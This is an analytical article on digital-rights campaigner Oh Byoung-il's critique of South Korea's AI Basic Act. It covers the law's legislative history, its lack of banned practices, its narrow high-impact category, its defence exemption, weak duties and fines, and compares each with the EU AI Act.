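# Oh Byoung-il's critique of South Korea's AI Basic Act

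## Oh Byoung-il, Jinbonet and the charge that the Act puts industry first

Oh Byoung-il, a digital-rights campaigner in Seoul, argues that South Korea's AI Basic Act promotes the AI industry and leaves people exposed to AI's harms. The National Assembly passed the Act, the country's general law on artificial intelligence, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It organises state support for AI development and places duties on businesses that provide AI. The most extensive duties concern "high-impact AI", meaning systems in listed fields, such as health care, hiring and lending, that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

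Oh wanted an AI law passed quickly, but he objects to what the Assembly put into it. He lists five faults in an article for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital-rights groups. The Act bans no AI practices. Its high-impact category is narrow and its penalties are weak. It refers to people affected by AI but gives them no remedies. It does not require makers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to disclose their training data. It also exempts AI used for defence and national security. Oh's broader charge is that both the government and the Assembly put industry first.

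### Oh, Jinbonet and the documents

Oh is a founding member of the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet. He has worked there full time since it opened in 1998 and has been its president since 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Byoung-il Oh* profile. In an interview with APC for Jinbonet's tenth anniversary, he traced the group to a general strike in 1997, when activists saw that computer networks could help them organise across borders. Jinbonet still provides web hosting, email and mailing lists to unions and civic groups. It also campaigns for privacy and free speech, against targets such as the resident registration system, CCTV and biometric databases. APC now lists it as the Digital Justice Network, "formerly the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet", but the two main documents of the critique use the older name.

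One of those documents is the APC article, which Oh wrote after Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025. The other, *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), is longer. It surveys AI in public administration, policing, schools and welfare, and covers the Act in its fifth and last chapter. Oh is one of its five authors. The first listed, Chang Yeo-kyung, directs the Institute for Digital Rights, which Jinbonet helped to set up in 2015.

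Jinbonet has also signed joint statements with the Institute, the lawyers' group Minbyun and the civic watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. In the most detailed, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), the four groups reviewed, topic by topic, the eleven AI bills then before the Assembly. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists others: one against the 2023 bill, one on the Act in November 2024, one on the draft implementing rules in September 2025, and one on 23 January 2026, the day after the Act took effect. Much the same organisations wrote all these statements, so the agreement among the statements adds little weight to the critique.

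In a June 2026 interview, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, Chang describes a new, wider coalition called AI Civil Action, which brings in environmental and women's groups and works mainly on the Act. Chang also agrees with Oh that the law "remains heavily centered on supporting the AI industry".

### How the Assembly made the law

Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, traces the Act to the government's National AI Strategy of December 2019, which already made "allow first, regulate later" the basic direction for AI rules. Between 2020 and 2023, the Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science ministry) convened four successive task forces, made up mainly of practising lawyers, scholars and other specialists. Park took part in the policy work, advising the ministry in 2021 against copying the European model and later chairing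 a group that drafted amendments to the Act.

On 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the Assembly's Science and ICT Committee approved a merged bill. It contained the 2019 principle, which Korean campaigners usually translate as "permit first, regulate later". Under this principle, companies may put AI products on the market by default, and the state restricts them only afterwards. Chang and colleagues cite the minutes as evidence that members barely debated the main issues. Civic groups called on the full committee to stop the bill. On 21 August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission of Korea, a state body that issues recommendations, urged the Speaker to remove the principle and add human rights impact assessments. The ministry pressed for passage before the Seoul AI Summit of May 2024, but the bill lapsed that month when the Assembly's term ended.

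Sources disagree about when the principle was removed. The four groups wrote in October 2024 that the previous Assembly had already deleted it, while Park dates its removal to the new one. Both can be right, because the ministry dropped the clause from its own text before the old Assembly dissolved, but two of the bills that members filed in the new Assembly restored it, as the four groups note in their opinion. The merged text of late 2024 left it out for good.

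That text combined nineteen bills. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both, which supports Oh's remark that the parties did not divide over the law. The Science and ICT Committee held a public hearing on 24 September and adopted the merged bill on 26 November, after two meetings of its review subcommittee. Oh cites the two meetings as proof of haste. They are good evidence that the Assembly's last round was hasty, since there were nineteen bills to compare. The work of the previous five years was slower, but the ministry directed most of it.

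A week after the committee's decision, on 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and soon lifted it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December and passed the Act twelve days later as one of a set of "people's livelihood" measures. The crisis may have drawn attention away from the bill, but it did not shape the text, which the committee had already settled.

The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes objections raised on 17 December at the session where the Legislation and Judiciary Committee cleared the bill. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party attacked the defence exemption and asked whether it would cover the tracking of lawmakers' locations during the martial-law episode. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered that the basic law should go ahead as a basic law and that separate statutes could follow. A culture ministry official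 asked for a duty to disclose lists of training data. Yoo replied that the government had settled the matter that morning and that the official had gone outside the chain of command.

These exchanges count against Oh's sweeping claim that "no lawmakers fought to protect citizens' safety and human rights". Kim Yong-min objected, and two of the earlier bills included protections. Kwon Chil-seung's provided for banning some AI, and Hwang Hee's gave users rights to an explanation and to object, though neither provision survived the merger. The evidence supports Oh's criticism of the result better than the claim that no lawmaker dissented.

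Civic groups had meanwhile written their own bill. Chang and colleagues say it was meant to prevent AI risks and provide remedies when something goes wrong. The groups failed to get it introduced as a bill, so on 3 December 2024, the day of the martial-law declaration, they submitted it as a legislative petition, with Kim Nam-geun of the Democratic Party as sponsor. By then the committee had adopted its own text, and the petitioners meant theirs as a starting point for later amendments.

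Their opinion of 31 October gives a good idea of what they wanted from a law at that time:

- a list of banned AI written into the statute
- separate duties for those who develop an AI system and those who put it to use
- compulsory impact assessments for high-risk uses, and penalties for breaches
- rights to an explanation and to complain, for anyone an AI decision affects
- a supervisor independent of the Science ministry

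Most of this follows European law, and the groups cite the EU AI Act throughout.

### The Act and its European model

The Act as passed has six chapters. The table groups its articles by function.

| Part | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions | 1–5 | Purpose, definitions, principles, scope |
| Institutions | 6–12 | Three-year national AI plan, presidential AI committee, AI safety institute |
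| Promotion | 13–26 | Research funding, standards, training data, start-ups, skilled staff, industrial clusters, data centres |
| Ethics and trust | 27–36 | Ethics principles and voluntary certification (27–30), binding duties (31–36) |
| Supplementary provisions and penalties | 37–43 | Includes the ministry's powers of investigation (40) and administrative fines (43) |

By Park's grouping, which assigns some of the supplementary articles to one side or the other, sixteen articles promote the industry and twelve regulate it. Only six articles impose binding duties on AI business operators, the Act's term for those who develop and provide AI or offer products and services built on it. Article 31 requires them to tell users about high-impact and generative AI and to label generated content. Article 32 sets safety duties for models that took very large amounts of computation to train. Articles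 33 to 35 deal with high-impact AI, and Article 36 requires larger foreign operators to appoint a representative in Korea. Counting articles is a crude test, since one strict duty can outweigh ten promises of support, but it does show that most of the drafting went into promoting the industry.

The EU AI Act, the model for South Korea's, sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and building face-recognition databases by scraping the internet, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems if they meet detailed requirements. Providers have most of the duties, and organisations that deploy the systems have some. A third tier, which includes chatbots and synthetic media, must meet transparency rules, and most other AI faces no special obligations. General-purpose models have separate rules. The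 bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus on AI, to delay them by up to 16 months, to December 2027. South Korea's rules for high-impact AI took effect in January 2026, before the European rules they were modelled on.

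### The industry-first charge

Oh calls South Korea an example of a global "race to the bottom", in which governments loosen their rules to keep their own companies from falling behind. Chang and colleagues call Korea a prime example. They take the idea of such a race from the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which warned that AI competition could lead to deregulation.

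How well "race to the bottom" describes the Act depends on the comparison. The Act is lighter than the EU AI Act, but Korea regulates AI more than Japan, whose 2025 AI law relies on guidance instead of penalties, or the United States, which has no general federal AI law. The Korean text also did not get weaker between 2023 and 2024. Chang and colleagues themselves list what it gained: a definition of affected persons, a right to report violations, powers of investigation for the ministry, and stricter labelling of deepfakes. The phrase better describes the pressure after the Act passed, when, as Oh reports, companies cited Trump's second term and the Chinese model DeepSeek in asking for further deregulation.

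The government and the industry answer that AI adoption is at an early stage, so the state should first help Korean firms compete abroad, and that it would not be too late to introduce rules on risk gradually. Oh replies that AI is already used across Korean society. Public institutions and companies use it to screen job applicants, who may have no way to notice bias. The police have reportedly finished developing and testing CCTV that identifies and tracks people and predicts behaviour. AI textbooks may collect too much data on schoolchildren, including what they study after class.

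Hiring is the strongest of these three examples because the systems were already in wide use. The police cameras had reached the end of trials, and Chang and colleagues describe the textbooks as planned for 2025. Oh also frames all three as questions about what might go wrong. The four groups' opinion gives more concrete cases. In November 2023 an industrial robot crushed a worker to death after misidentifying him as a box, and KB Kookmin Bank dismissed 240 call-centre staff after it introduced AI customer service. AI law can address safety failures like the first case, but the second is a labour dispute that the EU AI Act would not have prevented either. Oh goes too far in writing that AI systems operate "without any regulation". Korea's Personal Information Protection Act already gives people some rights over fully automated decisions, as chapter 1 of the February 2025 report explains.

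Two further arguments in the October opinion are stronger objections to waiting. Discussing banned systems, the groups point out that a ban is hardest to impose once companies have built the product and will fight for it, and that letting firms invest in something the state may later prohibit does not help the industry. They also question whether a promotional law was needed at all. An older statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, already gave the government a legal basis for supporting new technology, and the ministry had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. If the money and authority were already in place, regulation was the part that required a new law.

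The ministry hardly disputes Oh's reading of the Act's priorities. Its summary on the day of passage (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024) lists three elements: the new institutions, support for the industry, and a "trust foundation" for high-impact and generative AI. Park notes that before enactment the ministry spoke of balancing promotion and regulation. In its press release of 22 January 2026, the ministry said more bluntly that the Act "focuses on industry promotion" and keeps to "minimum necessary regulation".

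Others outside the campaign see the Act in much the same way. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the Act and social security, Yang (2025) finds that it mixes the European and American approaches, with somewhat more weight on promotion. In September 2026, twelve lawmakers led by Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party proposed a separate law on citizens' rights and public AI services. Kim (2026) reports in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* that they mean it to supplement an Act designed around industry, technology and safety.

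Groups sympathetic to industry make the opposite complaint. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* before the Act took effect. It judges the strategy and promotion chapters "broadly right" and the regulatory chapter harmful. It objects to definitions broad enough to cover ordinary software, to mandatory labels, to using computing power to measure risk, and to paperwork where it would prefer performance tests. Five days after the Act passed, the research arm of the Korea Internet Corporations Association made a similar case in a paper whose title calls the Act a promotion law that blocks industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*.

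The two complaints are mostly about different things, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that the law is about right. ITIF is concerned with what compliance costs firms, while Oh is concerned with how well the Act protects people such as job applicants and pupils. A vague duty to keep records can be expensive for firms without protecting those people. The two sides do disagree about labelling, which ITIF wants to make voluntary and which Chang and colleagues count among the Act's improvements.

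Park gives a different explanation for the law's regulatory provisions. The ministry division that handles AI descends from the old telecommunications regulator, which had expanded its authority from the post to telephone networks and then to internet platforms. Park thinks a general AI law on the European model let the division expand its authority again while other ministries were competing for the same role. Park also writes that ministry officials have implied informally that their main aim was a legal basis for promoting AI, and that they accepted regulation because they needed the support of the activist groups and progressive lawmakers.

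If Park is right, that supports what Oh says about the ministry's motives but weakens what he says about his own side's influence. Chang and colleagues write that the Assembly "completely ignored" the Human Rights Commission's opinion in its deliberations. But the "permit first" principle, the Commission's main target, was dropped, and Park holds that the backlash against it helped to stall the 2023 bill. Park's evidence on motive is thin. It consists of informal remarks and an inference from the ministry's history, reported by a critic of the European model. The concessions are easier to verify. The campaigners got the clause they most disliked removed and gained several smaller provisions, but the Act does not include the bans, remedies and direct penalties they had asked for.

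## Which AI systems the Act bans, covers and exempts

### The missing bans

Oh's first criticism is that the Act has no list of prohibited AI, which nobody disputes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* counts this among the Act's main differences from the EU AI Act. The amendment that the Assembly passed on 31 December 2025 did not add a list; the article titles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2026), include nothing on prohibited practices. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a law firm's guide that covers changes up to July 2026, describes the same gap.

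Article 5 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight practices. Three of them matter most for Oh's argument.

Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits. The EU bans it where the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. Kim and Shin (2025), in *Implications of the EU AI Act for South Korea's Social Security System*, single out social scoring as the unacceptable practice in the welfare field. Chang and colleagues describe a Korean system that looks for odd patterns in the use of welfare vouchers, such as late-night or batch payments, and suspends payment while officials check. This is probably not social scoring, because the system assesses each voucher use separately.

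The EU also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend "work" to recruitment, so an employer may not score an applicant's mood in a video interview. A Korean employer may do this under the Act, which would at most classify the system as high-impact AI.

The third ban, on real-time facial recognition by police in public places, has exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use, and the police need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once but must apply for approval within 24 hours. In practice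 this is closer to a warrant system than a complete ban. South Korea's Act contains neither the ban nor the approval step.

According to Chang and colleagues, the government answered that no country outside the EU had banned particular AI systems and that bans could hinder industrial development. The first claim was roughly right for national AI laws in late 2024, though in 2019 San Francisco had barred its own departments from using facial recognition. The claim has since become weaker, as Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill with a list of banned uses in December 2024, and a Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits social scoring by government bodies. Lack of precedent was also an odd objection because, according to Park, the lawmakers on the responsible committee wanted to be early movers with the first AI law.

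The claim about industry is hard to assess because Chang and colleagues report it without an estimate of the loss. The three bans above restrict how police, welfare offices, employers and schools may use AI, but do not restrict most commercial development. Firms that sell cameras or interview software would lose some domestic customers, but they already face the same bans if they sell in Europe.

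A better argument for the government is that other laws already forbid much of this conduct. DLA Piper notes that breaches of privacy and copyright remain unlawful when committed with AI. But in a project to upgrade immigration control at Incheon Airport, the authorities gave AI developers travellers' facial data, without proper consent or a legal basis according to Chang and colleagues. If so, existing rules did not stop a state body. Article 5 would probably not have stopped it either, since its ban on building face databases concerns images scraped from the internet or CCTV.

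### How a system becomes high-impact AI

Without bans, most of the Act's protection depends on which systems count as high-impact AI. Article 2 sets two conditions. The system must be likely to have a significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or to pose a risk to them, and it must operate in a listed field. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, gives ten fields:

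- energy supply
- drinking water production
- health care services
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgments or evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- the main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
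- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for services or charges for them
- student assessment from early childhood to secondary school

An eleventh item lets the government add fields by presidential decree. The field for student assessment was added late, and Chang and colleagues count it among the improvements on the government's earlier bill.

Article 33 requires an operator to review whether its AI is high-impact before providing a product or service. The operator may ask the Science ministry to confirm the answer "if necessary", and the ministry can consult a specialised committee and issue guidelines with examples. The EU also lets providers classify their own systems, but under its Act as adopted, a provider that decides a system in a listed area is not high-risk must document the assessment and register the system in a public database. Article 33 does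 not require a Korean operator to tell anyone that it has decided its system is not high-impact.

The ministry's rules of January 2026 made the category much smaller. On the day the Act took effect, the ministry issued a guideline for identifying high-impact AI, and it adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). According to Park's summary, the first version covers electricity and water supply only when fully automated, health care only when medical staff cannot actively intervene, and medical devices only in the highest risk class. It covers hiring when fully automated, loan review in certain cases where AI significantly affects the result, and public services in certain cases where the process is fully automated. It also covers school tests and student records, some police uses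 of biometrics, some nuclear facilities, and several kinds of transport, including self-driving cars at automation level 4 or above.

The statute does not make full automation a condition, but the ministry added it for several fields, largely excluding systems in which a person makes the final decision. Park reports that the ministry believes few uses other than level 4 self-driving cars currently qualify as high-impact AI, and that the rules are aimed at future risks. The enforcement decree exempts self-driving cars, autonomous ships, nuclear facilities and digital medical products from some or all of the operator's duties for high-impact AI if they comply with the laws of their own sector.

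This matters in hiring, Oh's best example of AI already in use. Suppose a company uses AI to rank a thousand applicants and a manager then picks from the top twenty. The EU's high-risk list includes systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The EU Act makes an exception for minor or preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile people. Under the Korean guideline as Park describes it, the manager's choice would probably take the system out of the high-impact category, even though the software had already eliminated 980 applicants.

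### The seven doubtful uses

The February 2025 report says the category is narrower than the EU's and that the status of seven uses is unclear. The table compares those uses with the fields in the Korean statute, as they stood before the guideline narrowed them, and with the EU's high-risk rules.

| Use named in the report | Korean statute | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric analysis outside criminal investigation and arrest | Not listed, unless it falls under another field such as hiring | Remote identification and sorting people by sensitive traits are high-risk; simple identity checks are not |
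| State powers such as investigation and prosecution | Biometrics listed; other tools only if they make public decisions | Lists tools for weighing evidence, predicting reoffending and profiling suspects |
| Emotion recognition | Not listed by name | High-risk, and banned at work and in education with narrow exceptions |
| Judgments and decisions by courts or the executive | Decisions by public bodies listed; position of courts unclear | Lists tools that help judges research or apply the law, and some executive decisions |
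| Running information and communications networks | Not listed | Safety components of critical digital infrastructure |
| Influencing elections and voters | Not listed | High-risk, apart from back-office campaign tools |
| Product safety | Only medical devices, transport and nuclear facilities | AI safety components in many regulated products, such as lifts and toys, if the product needs outside assessment |

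The EU rules cover all seven at least in part, so the report's comparison holds. But "unclear" is too mild for elections and communications networks, which are missing from the Korean list and which only a new decree or an amendment could add. Coverage is unclear for courts, prosecutors and emotion recognition, because it depends on how broadly one reads the fields for public decisions and for evaluations of individuals.

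The Korean text also goes further than the European one in those two fields. The EU names particular public decisions, such as those on welfare benefits and asylum, while the Korean statute refers to public bodies' decisions in general. Its wording on "judgments or evaluations" is similarly open. In education the EU list is broader, because it includes universities and vocational training. The statute that Oh criticised in early 2025 was therefore narrower than EU law on several subjects and potentially broader on others. The 2026 guideline removed much of that potential breadth, so the criticism that the law is too narrow is stronger now than when Oh first made it.

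### Too narrow for campaigners, too vague for companies

Companies also object to this definition, but they want it to make clear whether it covers them, while Jinbonet wants it to cover more uses. Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* describes complaints from industry and academia that the vague wording could apply to every company developing AI. Two months after the Act passed, a society of AI lawyers set up a committee of 65 experts to draft amendments. A senior ministry official replied that the government had chosen to enact the law first and refine it later, and would listen to both industry and civic groups.

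The society's president, the law professor Choi Kyoungjin, told Financial News (2026), "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation." Choi's main example was Article 2, which treats AI that "may have a significant impact" and AI that may "pose a risk" as the same thing. They differ because a reliable system that decides thousands of loans has a large impact even if it rarely makes mistakes, and a law aimed at risk might not cover it.

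Companies were still unsure about such questions in November 2026, although the guideline should have settled them. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described their doubts at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November. Loan screening and hiring are listed, but firms are unsure whether insurance pricing, automated investing and other personnel decisions also count. When AI produces a score and an employee decides, the firm has to work out how far the score influenced the result. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could hurt consumers without meeting the legal definition.

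Kang's most serious example is a bank that builds its own AI to screen loans. The Act regulates businesses that *provide* AI or AI-based products and services. The bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally, so it is not an AI business operator and need not tell applicants about the AI. Kang did not endorse this reading and asked for clearer rules to exclude it. But the ministry's own reading is similar. Park reports that the ministry's guideline leaves out businesses that use AI internally to develop their own products, as well as those that offer the results of AI as a service. A use in a listed field can therefore fall outside the Act because the law does not count the company using the AI as an operator.

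The EU's more detailed list answers several of Kang's questions. It covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, and promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers as well as hiring, but not automated share trading. A Korean list with that much detail would help companies plan and help Jinbonet see what the law leaves out, though the two sides would still disagree about which uses to include. In November 2025, while the draft decree was out for comment, Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that civic groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and industry voices warned that it would harm competitiveness.

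### Police cameras under the two laws

The police cameras that Oh cites combine several functions, which each law treats differently. According to Chang and colleagues, the police's technology plan includes intelligent CCTV, real-time behavioural analysis, automated tracking and crime prediction.

When police use a camera to compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list, EU law treats this as real-time remote identification and allows it only for the permitted purposes and with approval. If officers run the search later on recorded footage, the ban does not apply, but the system is high-risk. In South Korea, both searches would fall within the statutory field for biometrics if the aim is to investigate a crime or arrest a suspect, but classification is not automatic because the guideline covers only certain uses in that field. A general watch for troublemakers, with no crime under investigation,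 fits the statute's wording less well.

If a camera system predicts behaviour, Article 5 of the EU Act bans it from predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Article 5 would not prohibit an alert about someone climbing a fence, because the alert responds to something the person is doing. If the software infers a person's intentions from their face or gait, the EU Act classes it as emotion recognition, which is high-risk when police use it on the street. A system that flags crowded or dangerous places without assessing any individual could fall outside both the ban and the emotion recognition category.

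Predictive policing is the function that most worries Oh, but it is the least likely to count as high-impact under the AI Basic Act, which has no field for it. The Act defines biometric information as personal information that can identify someone, so software that analyses movement without identifying anyone probably falls outside the biometric field. The field for public decisions might apply, but its examples concern eligibility and charges, and an alert on a control-room screen is not obviously a decision. If an officer checks the alert before acting, the police could also argue that the system is not high-impact, given the ministry's general approach to human involvement. The Personal Information Protection Act would still apply to footage of identifiable people.

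### Defence and national security

Article 4(2) exempts from the Act any AI that is developed or used only for national defence or national security and is designated by presidential decree. On a plain reading, the word "only" means that a system the police also use for ordinary crime remains covered. Because the designation is made by decree, the executive decides which systems qualify. Kim Yong-min objected in committee that the exemption meant "broadly excluding everything", as The Asia Business Daily reports, and proposed treating defence AI as high-impact instead.

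Chang and colleagues call the exemption a "toxic provision" and write that the Assembly added it at the request of the National Intelligence Service, though they give no source for the request. They cite the agency's record of human rights violations and political interference, and the military's part in the martial-law episode that same month. They wanted the Act to cover defence and security AI, with special laws departing from it where necessary. The Act's general rules would then apply to these systems until such laws existed, whereas under the Assembly's version none of the Act's rules apply.

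In reply, the science minister offered separate defence legislation, but only "if necessary". Similarly, according to Park, the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee wanted to pass the whole bill first and complete it by amendment. DLA Piper's survey, which runs to July 2026, mentions no separate law on defence or security AI. A commercial guide could overlook a military statute, so this is only modest evidence that the gap remains.

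The campaigners can find little support in European law on this point. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private contractor uses it. No government has to designate the system first, so in that respect the European exclusion is broader than South Korea's. The EU has a legal reason for its exclusion, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. South Korea's National Assembly faced no such limit and could have adopted the alternative that Chang and colleagues propose.

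## Duties, fines and oversight

### What Article 34 requires

A business that provides high-impact AI must follow Article 34. In Park's translation, the operator has to:

- make and run a risk management plan
- make and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data, as far as this is technically feasible
- make and run a plan for protecting users
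- put people in charge of managing and overseeing the AI
- keep documents that show what it has done

The presidential AI committee can add measures. EU law imposes similar duties for high-risk AI, but it also sets requirements for data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, and providers must complete a conformity assessment before they sell a system.

Chang and colleagues complain that the Korean duties lack detail. Article 34 lets the Science ministry publish details, but provides only that the ministry "may recommend" that operators follow them. The ministry's January 2026 guideline breaks the five duties into about twenty tasks, such as analysing risks, testing, collecting feedback and training staff. Park, who wants less regulation than Oh does, also finds these tasks too general. The list is much the same for a hiring tool and a water plant, although job applicants need to know how the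 tool ranks people and the plant's safety depends on test procedures and incident logs.

The guideline also gives developers tasks that only the organisation running the system can do well, such as monitoring it in real time. A developer that sells hiring software usually cannot see what the employer's staff do with the scores. EU law requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer to oversee it. Under the Korean guideline, a developer could have a complete oversight plan even if nobody at the employer oversees the software.

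### An impact assessment that nobody has to carry out

Under Article 35, an operator "shall endeavor" to assess how a high-impact product or service will affect people's fundamental rights before providing it. Chang and colleagues doubt that a duty to "make efforts" will achieve much. Their doubt is reasonable, because Park confirms that an operator who ignores Article 35 faces neither an order nor a fine.

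The Act instead encourages assessments by requiring state bodies that want to use high-impact AI to give priority consideration to products that have undergone one. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this approach relatively novel. The incentive could influence companies that sell to the government, but a firm that supplies only private employers gains nothing from it.

The EU's assessment is compulsory, but for fewer organisations than the campaigners' comparison might suggest. Article 27 of the EU AI Act binds public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, when they deploy most kinds of high-risk AI. It also binds banks, insurers and other deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. All of them must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something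 goes wrong, then report the results to the supervisory authority. An ordinary company that uses AI to screen job applicants has no such duty, so Article 27 would cover the Korean hiring systems that worry Oh in public institutions but not in ordinary firms.

Another statute will close part of this gap. According to Park, from 28 February 2027 the Act on Promotion of AI and Data-Based Administration will require public bodies that deploy AI to assess its impact. Banks and insurers will still have no equivalent duty.

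Park also objects to Article 35 because the ministry assigns the assessment to companies that supply AI products. These companies often do not know where their customers will use the products, so they would have to assess imagined uses. This is a good reason to move the duty to the deployer, as the EU does, but not to leave the assessment voluntary.

Article 35 also requires an assessment to take account of groups "vulnerable" in relation to AI, which the Act defines as people who have difficulty using AI products and services. A draft amendment to the enforcement decree, which Shin & Kim summarised in May 2026, added job seekers, farmers and women returning to work, on the grounds that they have less access to expensive AI. Job seekers may also be vulnerable because an employer's AI rejects them, but the ministry did not add them for that reason.

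### Large models and their training data

Article 32 requires operators of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, the article applies only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people.

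The EU's threshold is ten times lower. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise, and the European Commission can also designate models below that line. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally face the EU's extra safety duties but fall outside Article 32. Park wrote in early 2026 that no Korean model reached the Korean threshold and that only a few American ones probably did, citing estimates of 3.8 × 10^26 operations for GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4.

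Article 32 also does not require anyone to disclose training data, which is Oh's complaint about general-purpose AI. Chang and colleagues argue that this omission could conflict with copyright and personal information protection. Without disclosure, a newspaper or an individual has little chance of finding out whether a developer used their material.

The closest Korean rule is in Article 34, which calls for an overview of training data, but only for high-impact AI and as part of the operator's plan for explaining results. The ministry's guidelines leave open whether a general-purpose model can itself be high-impact. The presidential AI council has told the ministry to exclude such models explicitly, which would mean that even this limited disclosure rule could not apply to them.

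In the EU, Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models released before the duty took effect in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's template asks for the main public datasets and the web domains from which the developer took the most content, but not for a list of individual works. The owner of a large news site could probably find its domain in a summary, but someone who wrote a single blog post probably couldn't tell whether it was used. Oh's charge is correct, but the European rule he prefers does not require full disclosure.

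### From a suspected breach to a fine

Enforcement starts when the ministry discovers a possible breach or receives a report or complaint, according to the legal guide publisher Chambers. Under Article 40, the ministry can then demand documents or send officials to inspect the business and its records. If the ministry confirms a breach, it can order the operator to stop or correct the breach. An operator that ignores the order faces an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, about US$20,000.

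A company that supplies a fully automated hiring system without assigning anyone to oversee it breaks the law. But if it appoints someone when the ministry orders it to, it pays no fine for the months in which it was in breach. Businesses therefore have little financial reason to comply before the ministry contacts them, which is the main weakness Chang and colleagues identify.

However, they overstate slightly when they write that breaches of high-impact operators' duties carry "no direct penalties". Article 43 lets the ministry fine some breaches without first issuing an order, including failure to tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and failure by a large foreign operator to appoint a representative in Korea. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, also lists refusing an inspection, but the Future of Privacy Forum's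 summary of Article 43 does not. The table shows how the ministry can respond to a breach of each duty.

| Duty | Response to a breach |
|---|---|
| Tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI (31) | Direct fine |
| Label AI-generated content, including deepfakes (31) | Order, then a fine if the operator ignores it |
| Manage the risks of very large models (32) | Order, then a fine if the operator ignores it |
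| Take the five measures for high-impact AI (34) | Order, then a fine if the operator ignores it |
| Try to assess the impact on fundamental rights (35) | None |
| Appoint a representative in Korea (36) | Direct fine |

The claim that there are no direct penalties is right about all the duties in Article 34, including risk management and human oversight, but every provider of high-impact AI also has a duty to notify users, and breaching it does carry a direct penalty. The notice goes to users, who may be hospitals or employers, and not necessarily to the patients or applicants the AI affects.

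### How the fines compare

IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* compares the Korean law with the EU's 7% maximum fine, which applies only to banned practices. For breaches of most duties on high-risk AI, the EU maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

For a company with an annual turnover of 10 trillion won, the EU ceiling of 3% is 300 billion won, which is 10,000 times the Korean maximum of 30 million won. EU authorities can also fine a company for the breach itself, even if it has not ignored an order.

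The gap is much smaller for small companies. The EU applies the lower of its two limits to small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups. A start-up with a turnover of 1 billion won would face a maximum fine of 30 million won under either law, and one with a lower turnover would face a higher maximum in Korea. Weak fines therefore matter most for large companies, for which 30 million won is trivial.

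These are maximum fines, and they leave out the cost of obeying an order. If the ministry told a large company to suspend a profitable service, the lost income could far exceed any fine. But a company that refused would face only the 30 million won fine under the Act, so compliance depends partly on the company's concern for its reputation and its relations with the government.

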